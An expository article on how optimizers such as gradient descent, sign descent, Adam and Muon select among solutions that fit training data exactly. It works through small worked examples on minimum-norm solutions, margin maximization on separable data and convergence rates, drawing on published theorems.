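# How Optimizers Choose Among Solutions That Fit the Training Data Exactly

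## What it means for an optimizer to choose among exact fits

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an optimizer changes the parameters step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Most optimizers use the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss.

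Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many parameter settings then do well on the training data, but most of them do badly on new data. An exact fit, or interpolating solution, is a setting that fits every training example. Some losses, such as the logistic loss common in classification, shrink toward zero without reaching it. For these, an exact fit is a setting that classifies every example correctly while the loss tends to zero.

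All exact fits have the same training loss, so something else must determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others, even though no term in the loss favors them. "Choose" is shorthand, since an optimizer follows its update rule until the loss reaches zero, without comparing fits. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have mostly judged optimizers by speed and have paid too little attention to the kind of solution each one finds.

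### One equation with infinitely many solutions

Take a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies each by the matching input number and adds the results. There is one training example, with input (1, 2) and right answer 5, so an exact fit is any solution of

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the model's error, and let the loss be ½r². The solutions, where r = 0, form a line through (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The gradient of the loss is r·(1, 2).

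Gradient descent (GD) subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, η, from the parameters at each step. Starting from (0, 0), every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the parameters stay on the ray from zero through (1, 2). With η = 0.1, the first three steps lead to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves each time. The ray meets the line of solutions at a right angle at (1, 2), so (1, 2) is the solution closest to zero, with a Euclidean norm of √5, or about 2.24.

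Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, not its size. From zero, both parameters rise by the same amount at each step, so the path runs along (1, 1) and meets the line of solutions at (5/3, 5/3). The steps have to shrink for sign descent to converge to this point, because with a fixed step of 0.1 it would alternate between (1.6, 1.6) and (1.7, 1.7) forever. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, proved convergence for models with a single training input, provided the step sizes tend to zero while their sum grows without limit. They also showed that the endpoint is the exact fit whose largest entry is as small as possible. In this example that entry is 5/3, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

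Both runs end with zero training loss, but on the new input (2, −1) the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 5/3. The training example doesn't constrain the prediction on this input, because the two inputs are at right angles. Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + s·(2, −1) for some number s, and its prediction on (2, −1) is 5s, which can be any number.

### The update rules

In the table below, g is the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, η is the learning rate (also called the step size), and the arrow means "is replaced by". Capital letters are matrices.

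| Optimizer | Update in symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (GD) | w ← w − ηg | Step against the gradient |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | w ← w − ηg_B | The same, with a noisy gradient from a random batch B of examples |
| Momentum | m ← βm + g; w ← w − ηm | Step against a decaying sum of past gradients |
| Sign descent | w ← w − η·sign(g) | Move every parameter by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss |
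| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g; v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²; w ← w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | Divide a running average of each slope by the root of a running average of its square |
| Muon | M ← βM + G; write M = UΣVᵀ; W ← W − ηUVᵀ | Step by the momentum matrix after setting its nonzero singular values to about one |

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the fifth rule in *Adam*. At step t, m̂ is m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ is v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), which corrects for both averages starting at zero. They suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that when ε = 0, Adam's first step is exactly a sign-descent step, and so is every later step if β₁ and β₂ are also zero.

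On the equation above, Adam with ε = 0 follows the path of sign descent even with its averages switched on. The second slope is always exactly twice the first, so the second entries of m̂ and √v̂ are also twice the first, and dividing m̂ by √v̂ cancels the factor of two. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. Let X be the table of training inputs and y the list of right answers. If X·sign(Xᵀy) is a multiple of y, then Adam moves from zero along sign(Xᵀy), which here is (1, 1). Their proof establishes the direction of the path but assumes convergence. If Adam converges here, it ends at (5/3, 5/3). A positive ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact. If ε were much larger than the slopes, Adam would behave like momentum and head for (1, 2).

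A single equation always meets that condition, but a dataset with many examples usually does not. Another reason not to read the sign-descent result as a general law comes from *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* by Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018). They studied steepest descent, a family of methods that measure the length of a step with different norms. They showed by example that a method can miss the exact fit nearest its start in its own norm, even with infinitely small steps, and that its endpoint can depend on the learning rate. On linear models, however, gradient descent lands on the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean distance from its start, whatever the step sizes or batches, as long as the loss reaches zero. Gradient descent with momentum does the same if it starts at zero.

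Muon updates weight matrices. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions (the columns of U and V) and a strength for each pair (the singular values, in Σ). Muon drops the strengths from its update, so the weights move equally far along weak and strong directions. In practice it approximates the resulting matrix, UVᵀ, with a Newton–Schulz iteration, a short run of matrix multiplications. PyTorch's version runs five rounds by default and works only on two-dimensional weights from hidden layers. A standard optimizer such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, handles the biases and embeddings.

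The gradient r·(1, 2), written as a matrix with one row, has only one singular value. Muon sets that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Muon therefore reaches (1, 2) when it uses no momentum and its steps shrink, as Qu and colleagues proved. A difference between Muon and gradient descent can appear only when the update has at least two singular values of different sizes, so the one-equation example cannot show one.

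How much these differences matter depends on the data. Wilson and colleagues built a dataset where they matter a great deal. The first number in each input is the correct label itself, +1 or −1, and the next two numbers are always 1. Each remaining feature is 1 for a single example and 0 for all others, and a positive example has one such feature while a negative example has five. Only the first number helps predict the labels of new examples. If most training examples are positive, the adaptive solution gives the first three features equal positive weight. Its score on a new example is then proportional to the label plus 2, which is either 3 or 1, so it classifies every new example as positive. Trained on the same data, SGD reaches the smallest-norm solution, which classifies every new example correctly. This proves that exact fits reached from the same starting point can disagree badly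 on new data. It doesn't establish that Adam usually generalizes worse, and Vasudeva and colleagues found datasets on which Adam generalizes better than SGD.

### Curvature

The Hessian, H, describes the shape of the loss around an exact fit. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measure how the slopes change as the parameters move. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward the most.

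In the one-equation example, the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) everywhere. Its eigenvalues are 5, in the direction (1, 2), and 0, in the direction (2, −1) along the line of solutions, so the sharpness is 5. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, so training converges only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

Every exact fit in this example is equally sharp because the model is linear, but exact fits of other models can differ in sharpness. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the product u·v, and fitting the data exactly requires u·v = 1. With the squared loss and an input of 1, the sharpness at an exact fit is u² + v². This is 2 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function.

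### Penalties, starting points and architectures

An explicit penalty changes the loss. Ridge regression, for instance, adds ½λ(w₁² + w₂²), so larger parameters increase the loss. On the one-equation example, its solution is (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), so with λ = 1 the model predicts about 4.17 instead of 5 and no longer fits exactly. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero reaches the same point without a penalty. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this match holds for linear least squares in general and warns that it is special to that setting. Practical training often mixes the two effects. For example, PyTorch's version of Muon also shrinks the weights a little at each step by default.

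The solution also depends on the starting point. If gradient descent begins at (3, 0) instead of zero, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit nearest to that start. On the input (2, −1), this model predicts 6, the same as before training. Sign descent from (3, 0) ends at (11/3, 2/3) and predicts 20/3. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) concludes that, in linear least squares, the smallest-norm result comes from a well-placed start and an arbitrary start leads to an arbitrary solution. The claim that gradient descent prefers small norms is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting point.

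The architecture, the form of the function that the parameters feed into, also affects which solution the optimizer reaches. Suppose the equation is still w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, but w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂. By the chain rule, each w moves at a speed proportional to its own size, so both grow exponentially, and w₂ grows at twice the rate of w₁. If both start at 0.0001 and the steps are very small, training ends near (0.016, 2.492). As the starting values shrink toward zero, the endpoint approaches (0, 5/2), the nonnegative solution with the smallest sum of entries. With those weights, the model predicts −5/2 on the input (2, −1), where the original model predicted 0. Zhao proves the general result for infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of a related family of models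 from infinitely small steps to the finite steps of GD and SGD.

Definitions of implicit regularization vary. Zhao's includes the effects of initialization and parameterization as well as those of the algorithm. A claim about the optimizer alone needs a narrower test, which is to change the update rule while holding the data, architecture and starting point fixed, and see whether training ends at a different point.

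### Limits, order and drift

Some results describe the solution that training approaches as time goes to infinity. The best known is from 2017, when *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, showed that gradient descent tends toward the largest-margin classifier. Such results are exact in the limit, but real training stops, and Vardi describes a case where this changes the outcome. Certain linear networks tend toward sparse solutions in the limit, but if training starts with large parameters and stops at a fixed small loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, the ordinary Euclidean norm describes the outcome instead.

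Other results describe the order in which a model learns. In the squared model above, w₁ is still 0.01 when w₂ reaches 1. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) finds a similar pattern in deep linear models, which learn incrementally, leading to sparse solutions. Results about learning order apply even when training stops early, while results about the limit of training may not.

A third group of results is about drift once the loss is near zero. In the one-equation example there is no drift, because the gradient is zero on the line of solutions and gradient descent stops there. In a network, the exact fits can form the floor of a curved valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. If noise or a large learning rate keeps an optimizer bouncing between the walls, it may also move slowly along the floor, from one near-exact fit to another, while the loss hardly changes. Different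 optimizers may reduce different measures of curvature during this drift, as the title of *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) indicates for Adam.

### Learned objectives

Exact fits can differ in their learned objectives as well as in their parameters and predictions. A learned objective is the goal that best describes what a trained network pursues, which may differ from the loss it was trained on. You can't tell from a perfect training score which objective a network has, because networks with different objectives can behave identically on every training example. To predict a network's behavior in new situations, it would therefore help to know which exact fits the optimizer favors, and whether it also favors some learned objectives over others.

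## Gradient descent and the largest margin on separable data

Gradient descent can settle at an exact fit with the squared loss, but not with the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow. A linear classifier predicts with the sign of its score, w·x, so multiplying every weight by ten changes no prediction. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, and gradient descent approaches one particular direction.

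Training data are linearly separable if at least one weight vector w classifies every example correctly, and usually infinitely many directions do. If we multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, a positive score always means a correct answer. Suppose this gives two examples, (2, 1) and (5, −1). The weights (1, 0) give them scores of 2 and 5, and the weights (2, 1) give them scores of 5 and 9. All four scores are positive, so both classifiers fit the data exactly.

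The weight vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1) differ in their margin, which is the smallest score divided by the norm of the weights. The margin is 2 for (1, 0) and √5, or about 2.24, for (2, 1). No direction has a larger margin than (2, 1), because a unit vector's score on the example (2, 1) can't exceed that example's length, √5.

The solution of the hard-margin problem, which is to find the shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1, points in the direction with the largest margin. Here the solution, ŵ, is (0.4, 0.2), which gives (2, 1) a score of 1 and (5, −1) a score of 1.8. Examples with a score of exactly 1 are called support vectors, so (2, 1) is the only one here. A small change to (5, −1) would not change ŵ. This problem uses the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin for other norms too, which matters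 because Adam approaches a different limit.

### The theorem

Soudry and colleagues proved their result under three assumptions. The data are linearly separable. The loss on each example falls smoothly to zero as its score u rises, and its slope shrinks like e⁻ᵘ. The learning rate is below 2/(βσ²), where β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. For the logistic loss β is 1/4, so the two-point example allows any learning rate below about 0.27. After t steps, the weights are then

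w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

For almost every dataset the residual ρ(t) stays bounded, and in the remaining cases it grows no faster than log log t. Since log t grows faster than log log t, the first term eventually dominates and the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ.

The starting point and the learning rate affect only the residual, whereas in least squares a different starting point leads to a different exact fit. Momentum made no qualitative difference in the paper's experiments. The theorem also has a version for more than two classes.

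Many classifiers add an intercept b to the score, usually through an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b² in the limit, while the standard support vector machine minimizes ‖w‖² alone, so the two can produce different boundaries.

### Why the closest examples decide the direction

The argument is simplest for the exponential loss, where an example with score u contributes e⁻ᵘ. Here zₙ denotes the n-th example multiplied by its ±1 label.

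The weights grow without bound. Let w* be any vector that separates the data. Each gradient step adds a positive multiple of every zₙ to w, and every zₙ has a positive score under w*, so each step increases the component of w along w*. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, so the norm of w and every score must go to infinity.

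As the scores grow, the examples with the smallest scores dominate the gradient. Each step moves w by η times the sum of e^(−w·zₙ)·zₙ. Along ŵ·log t, the example (2, 1) has a score of log t and a weight of 1/t in this sum, and (5, −1) has a score of 1.8·log t and a weight of 1/t^1.8. The ratio of the second weight to the first shrinks like 1/t^0.8, so it falls by a factor of about 250 between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. w grows like log t because steps of size 1/t add up to roughly log t.

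It remains to identify the limit. Almost all of the growth in w comes from the support vectors, and whatever w contained at the start becomes negligible. If the direction converges, its limit must be a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Scale it so that the smallest score is 1, and it has these properties:

ŵ = Σ αₙzₙ, where each αₙ ≥ 0, every score is at least 1, and αₙ = 0 whenever the score exceeds 1.

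These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. The hard-margin problem for a linear classifier is convex, so any point that meets them is the solution. In the example, ŵ = 0.2·(2, 1) + 0·(5, −1). The full proof by Soudry and colleagues also shows that the direction converges, which this sketch assumes.

### A limit that training approaches very slowly

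The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w(t) and its limit falls only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves that distance. Soudry and colleagues constructed a dataset on which these rates are tight, apart from possible log log t factors.

The two-point example has an exact solution for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Start from zero with the exponential loss and write w = a·(2, 1) + b·(5, −1), so that a and b record how much each example has contributed. Dividing the growth rate of b by that of a gives

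db/da = e^(−4a − 17b), and therefore e^(17b) = 1 + (17/4)(1 − e^(−4a)).

As a grows without limit, like 0.2·log t, b approaches ln(5.25)/17, or about 0.098. The example (5, −1) therefore makes a bounded contribution, most of it early. The path starts along (1, 0), 26.6° from the limiting direction, and then turns toward it. Time in the table is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

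| Time | Training loss | Angle from (2, 1) | Margin (largest possible: 2.236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6° | 2.229 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5° | 2.234 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8° | 2.235 |

The margin converges faster than the angle here because there is only one support vector. In general, the gap to the largest margin can also shrink as slowly as 1/log t.

Whether this slowness matters depends on the new input. The limiting classifier labels both (1, −3) and (1, −2.1) negative. Gradient flow labels (1, −3) negative from about time 20 onward, but it labels (1, −2.1) positive until about time 5 × 10¹⁴, which is longer than any real training run. The theorem therefore predicts a trained classifier's labels well for inputs far from the limiting boundary, but its predictions can stay wrong throughout training for inputs close to it.

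Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, using SGD with momentum. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains how both can happen. If the limiting classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the loss on that example grows with the norm of the weights, so the held-out loss rises like log t even while the error rate improves. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using held-out loss to decide when to stop training.

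The same experiment is weaker evidence that a slowly growing margin keeps improving a network. By epoch 400, the training error had already fallen to 0.07% and the held-out error to 9.1%. The next 3,600 epochs lowered the held-out error by only 0.2 percentage points.

Larger steps late in training can speed up convergence to the largest margin. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) divided the gradient by the current loss, which keeps the steps from vanishing. They proved that for linear models with the exponential loss, the gap to the largest margin then shrinks like log t/√t, where t is the number of steps. In a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, a similar method had a test error of 6.93%, compared with 9.90% for ordinary gradient descent and 4.45% for standard SGD with momentum and weight decay. The lower error than ordinary gradient descent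 doesn't establish that a larger margin caused the improvement.

### Losses with other tails

The proof relies on the exponential tail to make distant examples negligible. Nacson and colleagues relaxed this assumption, showing that gradient descent still finds the largest margin if the slope of the loss shrinks faster than every power of 1/u, under some technical conditions, including that the direction converges. With a polynomial tail, gradient descent can fail to find the largest margin because examples far from the boundary keep a fixed share of the influence.

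In the two-point example, if the loss falls like 1/u for large scores u, each point's weight in the gradient is 1/u². The limiting direction is then proportional to the sum of the points with those weights, and solving for it gives a direction close to (4, 1) instead of (2, 1). With the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a score is high enough, gradient descent typically stops at finite model weights that depend on where it started.

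Among the losses studied, those with exponential tails gave the fastest convergence to the largest margin at a fixed learning rate, but even for these the gap shrinks only as 1/log t.

### Steps so large that the loss oscillates

Neural networks often train with learning rates at which the loss rises and falls from step to step, a regime called the edge of stability. The proof above doesn't cover such rates, but Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that with the logistic loss, gradient descent converges to the largest-margin direction at any constant learning rate.

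They explain the mechanism with two examples, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), which pull w in opposite directions along the second axis. A large step can overshoot along that axis, but the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so a second weight that starts small never exceeds the learning rate η in size. The first weight grows at every step, which shrinks the gradients, and the oscillation dies out. The exponential loss's slope has no such limit, so each overshoot can cause a larger one. For γ below 1/4, η of at least 4 and suitable starting points, they proved that the exponential loss goes to infinity while the second weight changes sign at every step.

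Their theorem assumes that the support vectors span the data, though they conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary. The dataset (2, 1), (5, −1) violates it because the only support vector cannot span two dimensions. When training starts from zero, the loss on this dataset never oscillates at any learning rate, because the two examples have a positive inner product and a step that raises one score also raises the other.

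A large learning rate causes a different problem here. With the logistic loss and η = 10, the first step lands on (35, 0), where the loss is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The direction is still 26.6° from (2, 1), and the gradient is so small that turning by one degree would take about 10³⁰ more steps. The direction would eventually converge to (2, 1), but training could not run long enough to get close.

Research on large steps has concentrated on how quickly the loss falls. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) proved that for a large step size η, any oscillation in the loss ends within a number of steps proportional to η, and the loss then falls steadily. After T steps with η proportional to T, the loss is about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors. They also found a dataset on which the loss after T steps is at least a constant times 1/T if it never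 rises during the run.

The oscillation is much shorter than that bound allows. Crawshaw and Liu (2026) showed in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* that in two dimensions it has a maximum length that doesn't depend on η. The region of low loss widens along the largest-margin direction, so gradient descent needs longer and longer jumps to keep missing it. But every jump also increases w's component in that direction by at least a fixed percentage, so there can't be many of them.

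They conjectured that the same holds in any number of dimensions. In October 2026, Wen, Wen and Teng disproved this in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. With n examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the worst-case length still grows slowly, like log η raised to the power min(n − 2, d − 2). In three or more dimensions, an example that hardly affects the current step can become important again later, and this can happen repeatedly. In the same month, Gong and Li proved in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that with η = 1/ε, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε within a number of steps proportional to a power of log(1/ε). The power depends only on the margin and the rank of the data.

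None of these speed results guarantees a large margin. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues point out that when η grows with the step budget, their bound on the norm of w grows too, so they can't prove anything useful about the margin. For a fixed learning rate, the margin theorem applies in the long run, but if the rate is chosen to make the loss tiny within a few steps, the direction of w may still be far from its limit after those steps.

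If no linear classifier fits every example, the logistic loss has a finite minimizer, which is unique if the inputs span the space, as *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) explains. With large steps, gradient descent can settle into a cycle instead of converging to this minimizer.

### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ for some fixed k. ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, x), are homogeneous if they have no bias terms and simply stack their layers, in which case k is the number of layers. As with a linear classifier, only the direction of the parameters θ affects the predicted class. The natural margin is the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ.

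Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. With the exponential loss L, summed over examples, the smoothed margin is

log(1/L)/‖θ‖ᵏ.

It differs from the true margin by at most a constant divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ, and the difference vanishes as the norm grows.

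Their proof for gradient flow splits the motion of θ into an outward speed v, which changes the norm, and a sideways speed s, which changes the direction. The loss falls at the rate v² + s². Homogeneity supplies a second relation: ‖θ‖·v is at least k·L·log(1/L). Together these give

growth rate of log(smoothed margin) ≥ k·s²/(‖θ‖·v).

The right side is never negative, so the smoothed margin can't fall, and it rises whenever the direction changes. Lyu and Li proved a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps, but only for small enough learning rates and smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

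They also showed that any direction the parameters keep returning to satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem of minimizing ‖θ‖ while giving every example a score of at least 1. This left open whether the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction does converge for homogeneous linear and ReLU networks under gradient flow.

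Convergence is slow here as well, with the norm growing only like (log t)^(1/k). Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the margin was only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than standard floating-point numbers can represent. Longer training also made the networks more robust to small changes in their inputs.

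### Why a KKT point may not have the largest margin

Meeting the KKT conditions guarantees the largest margin for a linear classifier, but not for a network, because the network's constraints are not convex. For a network, the conditions ensure only that no small change improves the solution to first order, much as a zero slope can mark a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

Gradient descent on a small network can converge to a direction that meets the KKT conditions but doesn't have the largest margin. Let the network's output be u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and keep only the training example (2, 1). If u₁ and v₁ start at zero, their gradients are always zero, so they never change. If u₂ and v₂ start equal and positive, the parameters (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) grow in the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). This direction meets the KKT conditions and has a margin of 1/2, while the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) has a margin of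 1. The first direction isn't even a local optimum, since making u₁ and v₁ slightly positive increases the margin. On the new input (1, −2), the first solution's output is negative and the second's is positive.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) works out what the KKT conditions guarantee for several architectures. The table covers the limits gradient flow reaches after fitting the data.

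| Network | What the limit is certain to be |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network, any depth | The largest margin |
| Two-layer diagonal linear network, like the one above | Possibly not even a local optimum, but the largest margin if no hidden unit's weights are all zero |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU network | Possibly not even a local optimum, but a local one if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every example |
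| Two-layer network with shared weights, such as a convolutional network | Possibly not even a local optimum, even with nonzero inputs to every hidden unit |

Most of their counterexamples, including the small network above, need a specially chosen starting point, but the one for fully connected ReLU networks doesn't. For a particular dataset, they proved that a random start has a positive probability of leading to a limit that isn't locally optimal. In that case, one hidden unit grows without bound while another never changes, so the second unit's share of the parameter norm tends to zero.

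The phrase "gradient descent maximizes the margin" is therefore accurate for linear classifiers but too strong for most networks. Lyu and Li's theorem shows that the margin tends to grow and restricts where the parameters can end up, but there may be several KKT points, and the starting point can determine which one training approaches.

Many practical networks aren't homogeneous, because they have bias terms or connections that skip layers. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended the margin and KKT results to a class of these networks, but a KKT point of a nonconvex problem still need not have the largest margin.

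## How Adam, sign descent and Muon change which margin is maximized

On separable data, gradient descent moves a linear classifier toward the largest Euclidean margin because it is steepest descent with step length measured in the Euclidean norm. Optimizers that correspond to other norms tend toward the largest margin in those norms, so they can produce different classifiers from the same data.

### Steepest descent in a norm

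The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Steepest descent in a norm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of length in that norm. If g is the gradient, this direction is the vector u with ‖u‖ = 1 that maximizes −g·u.

In the Euclidean norm, u points opposite the gradient, which gives gradient descent. In the ℓ∞ norm, a step of length 1 can move every entry by 1, so the best step moves each entry by 1 in the direction that reduces the loss, which gives sign descent. In the ℓ1 norm, the entries share a total movement of 1, so the best step moves only the entry with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent.

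Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for separable data and the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm converges to the largest margin in that norm from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. If only one direction has that margin, the direction of the weights converges to it. The limit on step size matters because coordinate descent can converge to a different direction if each step fully minimizes the loss along the chosen coordinate.

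A short argument shows why the norm decides the margin, at least for infinitely small steps. Let γ be the largest margin in the chosen norm, and let u* be a vector of norm 1 that gives every example a score of at least γ. Moving along u* would lower the exponential loss L, summed over examples, at a rate of at least γL per unit of length. Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. After a path of length s from a starting loss L₀, the loss is therefore at most L₀e^(−γs), and the smallest score is at least γs − log L₀. Meanwhile, the norm of w has grown by at most s. Therefore

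margin ≥ (γs − log L₀)/(‖w₀‖ + s),

which tends to γ as s grows. No classifier has a margin above γ, so the margin converges to it.

The two examples from before, (2, 1) and (5, −1), have a different limit in each norm:

| Norm | Method | Limiting direction | Largest margin in that norm | Label of (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Gradient descent | (2, 1) | √5, or about 2.24 | Positive |
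| ℓ∞ | Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | Negative |
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | Positive |

All three classifiers label both training examples correctly, but the one from sign descent labels the new input (1, −1.5) differently from the other two. This difference also appears early in training. When the weights start at zero, the first step of sign descent changes only the first weight, because the two examples' slopes for the second weight cancel. Each later step adds η to both weights, so after t steps they are tη and (t − 1)η. Sign descent therefore labels (1, −1.5) negative from the fourth step onward, while gradient flow from the same start labels it positive throughout.

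Sign descent also gets close to its limit much sooner. After 1,000 steps its direction is within 0.03° of (1, 1), while gradient flow at time 1,000 is still 4.6° from (2, 1). Sign descent's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so its weights grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than the logarithm of that number. The version of steepest descent that Gunasekar and colleagues studied scales its steps with the gradient, so it converges slowly, like gradient descent.

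### Matrices and the spectral margin

A multiclass classifier has a weight matrix with one row per class. Its margin is the smallest gap between the score of the right class and that of any other class, divided by a norm of the matrix. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of all the entries, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Steepest descent in the spectral norm is called spectral descent, and it is a simplified form of Muon. It replaces the gradient UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ.

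*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved that sign descent converges to the largest margin relative to the biggest entry of the weight matrix, and spectral descent to the largest margin relative to its biggest singular value. Both results cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, and require linearly separable data, gradients from the whole training set and a learning rate that decays toward zero. After t steps, the gap to the largest margin shrinks like 1/√t, far faster than the 1/log t of ordinary gradient descent.

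A single training example can show the effect. Its input is the matrix diag(2, 1), which has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries of the input and the weights. When the weights start at zero, every gradient is a multiple of diag(2, 1), so gradient descent ends in that direction. Spectral descent sets both singular values of each gradient to 1, so it ends in the direction of the identity matrix, diag(1, 1). The weights from gradient descent then label the new input diag(1, −1.5) positive, while those from spectral descent label it negative.

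On this example, sign descent from zero also gives the identity. The two methods give different results when the singular vectors don't line up with the coordinate axes. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose singular values are 4 and 2, spectral descent still produces the identity, while sign descent produces a matrix with four equal entries.

### Two theorems about Adam

Adam resembles sign descent, and Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that it also maximizes the ℓ∞ margin for linear classifiers with two classes and the logistic or exponential loss. The theorem covers full-batch Adam with ε = 0 and β₁ ≤ β₂. The learning rate must fall to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, and it must meet a technical condition that the usual decay schedules satisfy. No entry of the gradient may be zero at the start. The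 examples (2, 1) and (5, −1) violate this last condition at w = 0, where Adam would divide zero by zero, but they satisfy it from a start such as (0.1, 0).

Adam's running averages stop mattering because the learning rate decays. A step of size η changes each score by at most a fixed multiple of η, so when η is small, each example's term in the gradient changes by only a small percentage. The running averages of the gradient and its square are then close to the current values, and dividing the first by the square root of the second gives about +1 or −1 in each entry. Much of the difficulty in the proof comes from entries where the examples' terms nearly cancel. If the learning rate decays like 1/tᵃ, the guarantee is strongest at a = 2/3, where the gap to the largest margin shrinks like log t/t^(1/3). At a = 1, the guarantee weakens to 1/log t.

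An earlier theorem seems to contradict this one. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam without momentum and its close relative RMSProp have the same kind of limit as gradient descent, a KKT point of the Euclidean margin problem. The result holds for full-batch training of homogeneous networks with the logistic or exponential loss, once the network fits the data. It covers infinitely small steps, and small enough finite steps if the network is smooth.

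Zhang and colleagues point out that a 2022 result gives the Euclidean margin for linear classifiers too, if ε is positive, so the architecture doesn't explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues assumed a positive ε, and every gradient eventually falls far below it as training continues.

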